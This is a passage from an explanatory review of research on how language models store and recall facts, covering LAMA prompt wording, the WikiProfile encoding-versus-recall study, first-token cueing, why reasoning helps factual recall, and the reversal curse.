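A fine-tuned model recited parts of a novel when given only a description of a scene. Around 2020, researchers began looking for cues that work on single facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) had introduced LAMA, a test that turns each fact into a sentence with a missing word for the model to fill in. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) then showed that the score depends on the wording. BERT, a small model from Google, completed "DirectX is developed by" with "Intel", but narrowly ranked the right answer, "Microsoft", first after "DirectX is created by". Choosing the best wording for each type of fact raised BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several wordings raised it to 39.6%. A larger version of BERT gained seven percentage points from better wording alone.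 Part of every score was guesswork, since always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would score 22.0%. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) also cites studies in which BERT guessed answers from superficial clues.

### Ten questions about one fact

In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues published WikiProfile, which asks about each of 2,150 facts in ten ways. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI both with and without "thinking", their word for reasoning before the answer, and drew eight responses to each question in each mode. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and graded the more than four million responses.

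Take the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The ten questions about a fact like this are:

- **Two source-like tasks.** The model reads the article up to the point where the club's name would appear, typically about 100 words. It then either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name.
- **Two direct questions**, in different wordings, which ask where Oasis played their first gig.
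- **Two reverse questions**, also in different wordings, which ask what band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
- **Four multiple-choice questions**, which repeat the direct and reverse questions with four options each.

A model passes a question if more than half of its graded responses are right. Calderon and colleagues leave out responses that are only partly right or don't attempt an answer, which make up less than 5%. A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two source-like tasks without thinking. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. Together these tests sort the facts into five profiles:

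- *Direct recall*: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- *Recall with thinking*: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- *Recall failure*: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- *Encoding failure*: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
- *Inference without encoding*: the model doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps because it worked the answer out from other facts or made an educated guess.

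Calling only the third profile "recall failure" is a narrow use of the term, because a model that answers without thinking also fails to recall the facts in the second profile.

### What the models store and what they recall

The table gives the results for seven of the 13 models, as shares of all facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
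|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The strongest models, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts despite encoding them, and thinking reduced this to 11–12%. So most of their failures on this test were not due to missing knowledge. The encoding rates would probably be lower for facts from other sources, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose a source that developers are likely to include in pretraining data.

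In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they did not encode, which fits the researchers' view that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models lack this training and only received a prompt to reason step by step. According to the table, this prompt recovered about a third of the facts that GPT-4.1 encoded but could not recall directly, and about a fifth for Gemma3-27B.

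Larger Gemma models seem both to store more facts and to recall more of what they store. Direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the 1B model to 47% in the 27B model. Calderon and colleagues conclude that size improves storage more than recall. In their results, the share of all facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly also grew with size, reaching 40% in the 27B model. That share can grow even as recall improves, because larger models encode more facts that they could then fail to recall.

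### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21.3 points.

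Multiplying the two rates gives the share of facts that Gemini-3-Pro both encoded and recalled, which was about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, with no change in its recall rate, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. Most of the difference therefore came from recall, although people have usually taken poor scores on rare facts as a sign that models never encoded them. The gap in recall was also larger than the gap in encoding for nine of the other 12 models, but not for the three smallest Gemma models, which had often failed to encode the rare facts at all.

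Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts, where direct recall was weaker, and by 11.3 points on popular ones, which cut the gap between the two to 12.5 points.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Thinking raised the direct score by 12 points and the reverse score by 19, which narrowed the gap from nine points to two.

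In multiple choice, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions and fail only when they have to produce the answer themselves.

Success on multiple-choice questions such as "What band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" shows that the fact is in the weights in some form, but not that the model has stored a link from the club to the band. The options include Oasis, so the model could pick the right one by checking where each band first played, which is the direct question again.

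Looking only at encoded facts could bias the comparison in favour of the direct questions, because the source-like tasks ask for the same answers as those questions. The gap remained when the researchers included all facts, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

### Why rewording made little difference

Each question had two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's language and the other conversational. For example, a question about the Scottish band Love and Money referred to "three former members of Friends Again" in one version and "three guys from Friends Again" in the other. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant difference between the two styles.

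Differences in both the models and the grading may explain why this seems to contradict the results from BERT. LAMA accepted only one exact word. When Jiang and colleagues put the company's name first in the DirectX sentence, BERT's top five guesses included "They" and "It", which fit the sentence without answering the question. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to wording reported for newer models also comes from rigid grading. For Gemma-2, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 0.28 when fixed rules extracted the answers and 0.005 when another model judged them. WikiProfile used a model as judge, so it would not have penalised a right answer for its form.

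Wording could still matter for particular facts even if it has no effect on average. If a model recalled 50 facts only when asked formally and 50 others only when asked conversationally, the two averages would be identical. The correction for running 104 tests is also strict, so a difference of a few points in one model could have gone undetected. Both wordings were clear, polite questions, so the result is weak evidence about loaded ones like those that led the censored models to give false answers.

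### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. This difference alone would create a gap between the two rates. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing any question, independently of the others and regardless of whether it saw the source text. It would count as encoding 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts and knowing 0.8⁴ = 41%. This calculation exaggerates the gap, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, but the criteria always bias the results toward more encoding than knowing.

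GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts but knew only 61.6% of them without thinking, a gap of 34 points. If we count only the direct questions, it recalled 82.9% of the encoded facts, or 79% of all facts, and the gap falls to 16 points. So about half of the 34-point gap comes from facts that GPT-5 could recall when asked directly but not in reverse.

Whether those facts belong in the gap depends on why the model is being tested. Failing the reverse question is a weakness, because a user who knows the club but not the band can't ask the direct question. But a plain question about Oasis would have been enough to show whether the model contains the fact at all.

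The remaining 16 points still come from comparing a requirement to pass one task out of two with a requirement to pass both. A cleaner test would compare the second source-like task with the formal direct question, because both ask the same thing in nearly the same words and only one includes the passage.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether the pass mark of one half mattered by trying five others. The strictest, 0.99, required all of a model's graded responses to a question to be right. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so the high encoding rates don't depend on questions that a model got right only slightly more than half the time. At every pass mark, more than 10% of the facts were ones that models recalled only with thinking.

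### Could the passage give the answer away?

A 100-word passage may let a model guess a name it never stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by having Gemini-2.5-Pro look for words whose type is clear from the preceding text but whose exact identity requires knowledge. Its instructions rule out "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa", for example, because anyone who knows where Johannesburg is could supply the country. Three further checks, including one for answers that common sense could supply, cut the number of candidates from 33,709 to 12,031. The researchers also turned thinking off for the source-like tasks so that a model could not reason its way to the answer.

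Some of the chosen facts may be guessable. One example rated excellent in the instructions for choosing facts introduces Liam Broady as "a British professional", and the missing words are "tennis player". A model that had never heard of him could get this right by guessing among a few popular sports.

Gemma3-1B, the smallest model, was given the same passages and encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so most of the answers are not obvious from the text. A stronger model would guess better, but we don't know by how much. Testing models on passages about events after their training data ended would measure this directly, since they could not have stored the missing names.

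Badly written questions would distort the results in a similar way. If a reverse question has two valid answers and the key lists only one, a model that gives the other appears to have a recall failure. Calderon and colleagues used Google Search to find ambiguous questions and dropped any fact that had one. They then checked by hand 237 facts with at least one question that four leading models all got wrong, and removed 43. They found three errors in a sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong. Faulty questions could therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

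The grading also looks reliable. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the same grade to 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses, and most of the disagreements were over partial answers or non-answers.

### Supplying the first token

A cue much shorter than a passage can also bring back a fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the right answer and let them write the rest. They call this First-Token Cueing and compare it to helping someone remember a name by telling them its first sound.

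The study tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. It excluded single-token answers, about a tenth of the total, because for those the cue is the whole answer. On the rest, the cue corrected between 40% and 50% of each model's errors, except for the three least accurate models, where it corrected between a fifth and 40%.

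Llama-3.1 8B originally got about 62% of these questions right. The cue corrected 46.3% of its errors and turned 5.5% of its right answers into wrong ones, raising its accuracy to about 76%. Llama-3.1 70B originally made a third fewer errors, and the cue corrected almost the same share of them (46.7%).

The first token matters so much because it effectively determines which answer the model gives. Sok and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B's uncertainty was highest at the first token of its answers and dropped sharply afterwards. When they supplied progressively more of the right answer, the first token alone corrected more of this model's errors than all the additional tokens combined. Across the 16 models, the cue fixed about two thirds of the errors in which the right token had ranked second to fifth, but only 30% of those in which it had ranked below the thousandth.

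### Recall or a good hint?

The first token also narrows the possible answers. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing anything about those games. Sok and colleagues therefore call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable" and ask separately whether the models had stored the facts.

Several of their controls changed the token. A random token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. For the two Llama-3.1 models, a plausible but wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference to the 8B model. These results show that the gain doesn't come merely from starting the model's reply. They don't settle the objection, though, because a correct hint would also help a model that was guessing, and a wrong one would mislead it.

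Sok and colleagues ran a better control on the two Llama-3.1 models, based on how much each first token reveals about the answer. A token that begins only one answer in the question set reveals more than a token that begins many, so if the cue worked only as a hint, it should help most when its token begins a single answer. They took questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely choices and measured how far the cue beat the best answer the model could reach from those choices. The advantage was about 8 points for tokens that begin one answer, 10 to 16 points for tokens that begin between two and 20, and close to zero for tokens that begin more than 20, which reveal very little.

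The strongest control used *crossed cues*. The researchers again took questions for which the right opening was not among the model's likely choices, and paired those with the same type of answer, such as two places. They ran each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. Each token was therefore the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for the other, which cancels out any peculiarities of the tokens themselves. The main comparison covers questions for which the model had originally given the two tokens similar probabilities.

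Llama-3.1 8B followed both kinds of cue, changing its answer in 74% of cases after the right token and in 78% after the wrong one. But on 66.7% of the questions, it was more confident in what it wrote after the right token than after the wrong one. For the other three models in this experiment, the figure was 60% to 65%. A model that was only using the token as a hint should have shown no preference, which would give 50%.

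The effect is clear but modest. After the same correction for lucky guesses as in the true/false puzzles, a preference of 60% to 67% means that the models recognised the right opening in about a fifth to a third of these questions. They were difficult because the models had given the right opening little probability without the cue. Such questions account for 57% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors. In the other 43%, the model had already given the right opening a reasonable probability but chosen something else, so the cue needed to add less.

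Sok and colleagues also checked whether the cue fixes the same errors as reasoning does. They had Llama-3.1 8B reason step by step about each question 16 times. For 59.3% of the questions it had originally answered wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was right. The cue fixed 59.9% of those errors and 26.6% of the rest. With the 70B model, the cue fixed 61.0% of the errors that reasoning fixed at least once and 33.8% of the rest.

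They treat a right answer in any of the 16 attempts as a sign that the model encodes the fact, a criterion they attribute to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without letting the model reason first, because reasoning can also reach an answer by inference or an educated guess. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If a question has only a few plausible answers, a model is likely to give the right one both within 16 attempts and with the help of a first token, whether or not it has stored the fact.

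We can still use the 26.6% to estimate roughly how often the cue brought back stored knowledge. Suppose that the 26.6% is all guessing, and that the cue makes guessing equally easy on the errors that reasoning also fixes. By the same correction as before, the cue then brought back stored knowledge in about 45% of those errors, or 27% of all errors. The cue also corrected another 19% of all errors, which would be good guesses. The 27% could be too high if questions that reasoning can solve are easier to guess, or too low if some of the 26.6% is real knowledge that 16 attempts at reasoning did not reach.

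The gain from supplying the first token doesn't count as headroom, because the tester has to know the answer to choose the token. Sok and colleagues tried to find the right opening without knowing the answer. They made Llama-3.1 8B start an answer with each of the 26 letters and ten digits, then used the model's probabilities to choose among the 36 results. At least one of the 36 was right for 64.2% of the questions, compared with 50.0% for the model's normal answers (by a strict match with the reference). But choosing by probability raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. When the model's own first character was wrong, its confidence was usually higher after the right character than after most of the alternatives, but in about 60% of cases it was higher still after the original wrong character.

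## Why does thinking help with facts that need no reasoning?

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps even with questions such as "Who is the author of [X]?", which have no steps to work out as an algebra problem does. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to think had encoded but could not recall directly. A model that thinks before it answers can write its own cues, whereas a tester must know the answer to supply its first token as a cue.

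In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why thinking helps with these facts. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which let the user switch thinking on or off. The weights are the same either way, so a difference in score can't come from a difference in stored knowledge.

### Thinking switched on and off

The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates such as "What music label is [X] represented by?". They drew 100 answers to each question with thinking on and 100 with it off, then compared pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gap often widened as k grew, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled pass@k, including for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified.

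Thinking helped no more on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones. Few questions had those labels, so the test could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that thinking mostly improved recall.

Gekhman and colleagues sum up the benefit in one number:

Ω = Σ k × (on_k − off_k) / off_k ÷ Σ k,

where on_k and off_k are pass@k with and without thinking, and k runs from 1 to 100. Ω was higher for weaker models, which they take as a sign that those models have more hidden knowledge. The measure itself favours that result, because a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100% and a rise from 50% to 60% as only 20%. About half of the weight also falls on values of k above 70, where lucky guesses matter most.

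### Meaningless filler

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Text between the question and the answer allows more computation, regardless of its content, because the model can use what it computed at earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase once helped less, so switching to thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

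With its real reasoning, the model got 27.9% and 56.9% right on nearly the same questions. Filler therefore accounts for most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, but it never matched real reasoning on pass@k as a whole.

Results from other studies of filler differ on how general the effect is. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains on question answering and mathematics, especially in smaller models. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler helped some open-weight models, but only when it came after the question. That fits the explanation, since a model processes text from left to right and can't start work on a question it hasn't reached. However, *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect on frontier models answering a wide range of tasks without reasoning, though repeating the question helped some of them a little. Gekhman and colleagues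 ran their filler experiment on only one model, so their result may not hold for others.

### Related facts as cues

When reasoning, the models mostly listed possible answers, planned web searches they could not run, and stated facts related to the question. They rarely made deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help a model recall the answer, much as thinking of one thing can remind a person of another. They call this *factual priming*.

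The researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro extract the facts from Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning. They then removed facts that only repeated the question, and statements that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. With thinking off, Gemini-2.5-Flash did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of the same length. Putting the facts where the model's reasoning normally goes worked even better. On EntityQuestions, this worked as well as full reasoning, with far less text.

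Gemini-2.5-Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order. The researchers deleted the statement about the tenth king and gave the rest of the list to the model with thinking off, and it answered correctly. The other names show what a king of that dynasty might be called, but the model still had to recall "Birendra" from its weights.

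A list could reveal the answer by mentioning it in another context, so the researchers tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank but remained much larger than that of meaningless text.

### When the recalled facts are false

The cues a model writes for itself can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in all 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. When every fact was correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 71.1% on EntityQuestions. When at least one fact was false, the final answer was right 26.4% and 32.2% of the time.

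Much of this gap could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing correct and faulty reasoning on the same question. They plotted the share of right answers after faulty reasoning against the share after correct reasoning, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They took a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts do harm. But some shares are based on as few as ten answers, and random error in the shares on the horizontal axis would flatten the line even if false facts had no effect. The average difference between the two shares across questions would be better evidence.

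Choosing only reasoning that contained facts, all of them correct, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These gains don't cleanly measure how much the model could improve on its own, because checking the facts with a web search brings in outside information. Choosing reasoning that contained any facts, true or false, needs no search and gave accuracies of 30.2% and 58.4%, respectively.

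### Training a model to recall

Most reasoning models learn to reason on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. Ma and Hewitt instead used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward based on its final answer, with a small penalty for the wrong format. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on its own reasoning that had led to correct answers.

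The table shows accuracy by their looser grading, except for StrategyQA, which uses exact matching.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned on its own correct reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
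| StrategyQA (questions with implicit steps) | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

Measured by exact matching, the TriviaQA gain would be 27.1 points instead of 9.9, but much of that came from the model learning to give only the answer. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, with a stock phrase in place of reasoning, left TriviaQA accuracy at about 26%, compared with 45.2% for the original model when it had to answer without reasoning.

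The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer than the original model's, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and did not look better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately gave the correct answer, Rudyard Kipling.

### Does the training reveal facts or add them?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model the facts in its training questions, because rewarding a lucky guess makes the model more likely to give that answer again. Ma and Hewitt don't report checking whether any facts appear in both the training and test questions, so the gains on the other four sets are better evidence of recall than the gain on TriviaQA.

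Yang and colleagues, who did remove such overlaps, trained models to answer without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. Two other small models made similar gains. None improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, where they started at 4–5% and correct answers were too rare to reward.

Some of these gains may have come from answers becoming easier to grade. People marked 200 of the answers, half from before training and half from after. They accepted 56% of the earlier answers and 64% of the later ones, while the grading model accepted 45% and 59%. The sample is small, but it suggests that training partly taught the models to phrase answers in a way the grading model recognised.

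The rest looks mostly like better access to stored facts. When Yang and colleagues drew 256 answers per question, the original models came close to the trained ones, so they could already produce most of the right answers, but with low probability. The trained models also correctly answered 6–13% of the test questions that the original models had missed in all 128 samples.

In a more direct test, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*) trained Qwen3-8B on facts that were probably absent from its pretraining, judging by how rarely the names in each fact appeared together in large text collections. They then tested it on common facts that it had failed to give in three attempts. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so training on a question about a book's author, for example, could not help the model answer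 another author question in the test. Accuracy on the common facts rose from 0% to 10.1% after reinforcement learning, but only to 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

The 0% is partly due to selection, because a model that fails three times may succeed on the fourth. The supervised fine-tuning result suggests that this effect is small. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own latest correct answers raised accuracy to 9.62%, almost as much as reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on correct answers collected once, before training, gave 2.40%. The benefit seems to come from the model continuing to search its memory as it improves.

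### Lucky guesses among 100 samples

Yang and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained models narrowed with more samples. Gekhman and colleagues often found that the gap between thinking and not thinking widened, and concluded that thinking lets a model give answers it effectively can't give otherwise. However, pass@k counts a question as correct if any of k sampled answers is right, so it also counts lucky guesses.

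One example question is when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Suppose a model has no idea and considers 50 years equally plausible. If it guesses afresh each time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 answers will be right. If it repeats one wrong year 90% of the time and guesses only in the other 10%, the chance is 18%. Thinking could therefore raise pass@100 greatly just by making the answers more varied.

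Gekhman and colleagues limited this problem on EntityQuestions by choosing four relations with many possible answers: authors, spouses, manufacturers and music labels. This works well for spouses but less well for music labels, because a model that knows a singer's genre and country could narrow the labels down to a few dozen.

Thinking also raised the accuracy of single answers, which random variety would not do. And for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the sampling settings were the same in both modes. They differed for Qwen3-32B, the model behind the near-doubling. With thinking off, it could choose only among the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability, compared with 95% when thinking was on. Some correct answers may have been out of reach because of that cut-off. (Its temperature, another setting that controls variety, differed slightly in the opposite direction.)

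A stricter measure would require more than one success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows, pass@k comes to show only whether a model has any chance of being right. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. With τ at 10%, a model would need at least ten right answers in 100 attempts, and one guessing at random among 50 years would almost never pass. Yang and colleagues similarly treated one or two right answers in 128 as too close to noise to classify.

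### Why many knowledge tests show smaller gains

Thinking can add many points to a model's score on factual questions. Most studies of prompting find a gain of one or two points, partly because many of them test models that already think. Zhao and colleagues found that making these models think for longer rarely helped, but switching thinking on helped several of them. The table shows their results on SimpleQA. The last two columns count only the questions the model tried to answer.

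| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Right when attempted, off | Right when attempted, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (off = minimal) | 20.1% | 41.4% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini (off = minimal) | 15.0% | 22.1% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8% | 9% |

With thinking, GPT-5 became much more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost ten points, mainly by attempting more questions. Much of that gain may therefore have come from questions it could have answered without thinking but had skipped. Qwen3-14B gained nothing, perhaps because it had not stored these obscure facts.

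Thinking also helps less when a model can already recall the fact, as with the popular facts in WikiProfile. It helps less on multiple-choice tests too, because the options serve as cues.

Finally, the model must be able to use the extra text. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason by imitating a larger one gained less than a percentage point. A detailed prompt can partly make up for missing training. Zhang and colleagues asked models what medical codes stand for and told them to work through the chapter and neighbouring codes first. This prompt raised the score of the Kimi-K2.5 version that does not reason by default from 69.9% to 87.5%, but raised the reasoning version's score only from 90.5% to 91.1%.

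## Why can a model give a fact in one direction and not the other?

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. In the paper that named it, *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) taught models invented facts in one order and tested them in the other.

### Invented facts

The researchers had GPT-4 make up people with unusual achievements, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on short sentences about these people. The name always came before the description for 30 of the facts and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The model could have learned these facts only from the training sentences, so the researchers knew which order it had seen.

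When the largest GPT-3 was trained on facts that put a name before a description, it gave the right description for 50.0% of the names but never gave the right name for a description. For facts that put the description first, it got 96.7% right in the trained order and 0.1% in the reverse order. Using a larger model, a larger dataset, or extra facts stated in both orders did not improve accuracy in the reverse order.

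A model that answers wrongly might still have learned a weak link, which would make the right name more probable than other names but not the most probable. To test this, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the right name (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it) with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the runs, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

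The same models could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when "A is B" was in the prompt, but not when they had only been fine-tuned on it. When given a prompt with a sentence about an invented person and asked for the person's name, even the smallest version of GPT-3 answered correctly almost every time.

### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular people on IMDb, a film database. It named the right parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. GPT-4 had ten tries at each question and needed only one right answer, but it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs. (A chart in the paper gives 28%, probably the average for one try.) For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her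 son when given her name.

The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so a model with equally good recall both ways would have scored close to 100%. The test was a little unfair because it asked for any child of the parent but gave GPT-4 no credit for correctly naming a celebrity's brother or sister. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private people. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap, and the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

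The two experiments support different conclusions about hidden knowledge. A low score on reverse questions clearly hides knowledge only when the facts are real. GPT-3 had stored the invented facts, because it could state many of them in the order it had learned. But Berglund and colleagues found no trace of a link from the description back to the name, so rewording the reverse question would not have helped. For real facts, large models can often retrieve the answer. GPT-4 named the child for a third of the pairs, and the models that Calderon and colleagues tested on Wikipedia facts recognised reverse answers in multiple choice that they could not produce unaided.

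### Why training strengthens only one direction

A left-to-right model learns from a sentence by predicting each word from the words before it. Take "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", and write A for the name and B for the film. Training raises

log p(A) + log p(directed | A) + log p(B | A directed).

The last term strengthens the link from the name to the film. No term rewards the model for predicting the name from the film.

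If a model's probabilities were consistent, learning the sentence would change its predictions in both directions. By Bayes' rule, p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B), where A is the name and B is the film, so if the film becomes far more likely given this name than in general, the name must also become more likely given the film. But a neural network computes the two predictions from different prompts, and ordinary training doesn't force them to be consistent. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each update may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B.

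*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that, in a much simplified model with one layer, continued training on "A is B" brings the probability of B given A close to one, while the probability of A given B never rises above chance.

The order of the names seems to matter more than how the sentence describes the relation. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) reports an experiment with sentences about parents and children, some with the child's name first and others with the parent's. Models did much better on questions that kept the names in their training order, and it made almost no difference which relation the sentence stated.

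Ordinary text often gives a fact in both orders. An article may state that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space and later begin a sentence with "As the first woman in space". *RECALL* (2025) studies natural patterns in training text that weaken the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that such repetition helps mainly with common facts, since many rare facts appear only once and so in only one order. That would explain the celebrity results, because many texts about Tom Cruise mention his mother but few begin with her. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a general law about how unevenly words and names occur rather than on a count of how often each order appears.

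### Training in both directions

If left-to-right prediction causes the problem, a different training task should reduce it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with GLM, which can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill a gap using the text on both sides. They also developed BICO, a method that lets Llama see later text during training and has it fill in hidden tokens. After training, Llama reads from left to right as usual.

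Golovneva and colleagues changed the training text rather than the model. They trained on every passage twice, once in its normal order and once reversed. To keep names readable, they either left names intact while reversing everything else, or cut the text into random chunks and reversed the order of the chunks.

Both groups used the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. The table shows how often the models could give the name from the description after seeing only sentences that began with the name.

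| Model | Changed training | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with changed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Filling gaps | 0% | 88% |
| GLM-10B | Filling gaps | 0% | 74% |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-13B | BICO | 0% | 72% |
| Llama-2 7B | Reversed text, names intact | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-2 7B | Reversed text, random chunks | 0% | 99% |

The two GLM rows are the cleanest evidence that the training task matters, since each compares the same model on the same facts.

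Getting a description from a name was harder when the training sentences had begun with the description. Only the random chunks worked well, with 70% accuracy. BICO barely increased the number of right answers, but it made the right description more probable, which showed that the models had learned something. Lv and colleagues suggest that the models were uncertain which description to give, because a person usually fits many.

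The gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text in both orders and gave it the celebrity test. With ten tries per question, it named the child for 10.4% of the parents, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same computing power on text in the normal order. Both models named the parent for only about 4% of the children, so they had probably not learned most of these facts in either direction.

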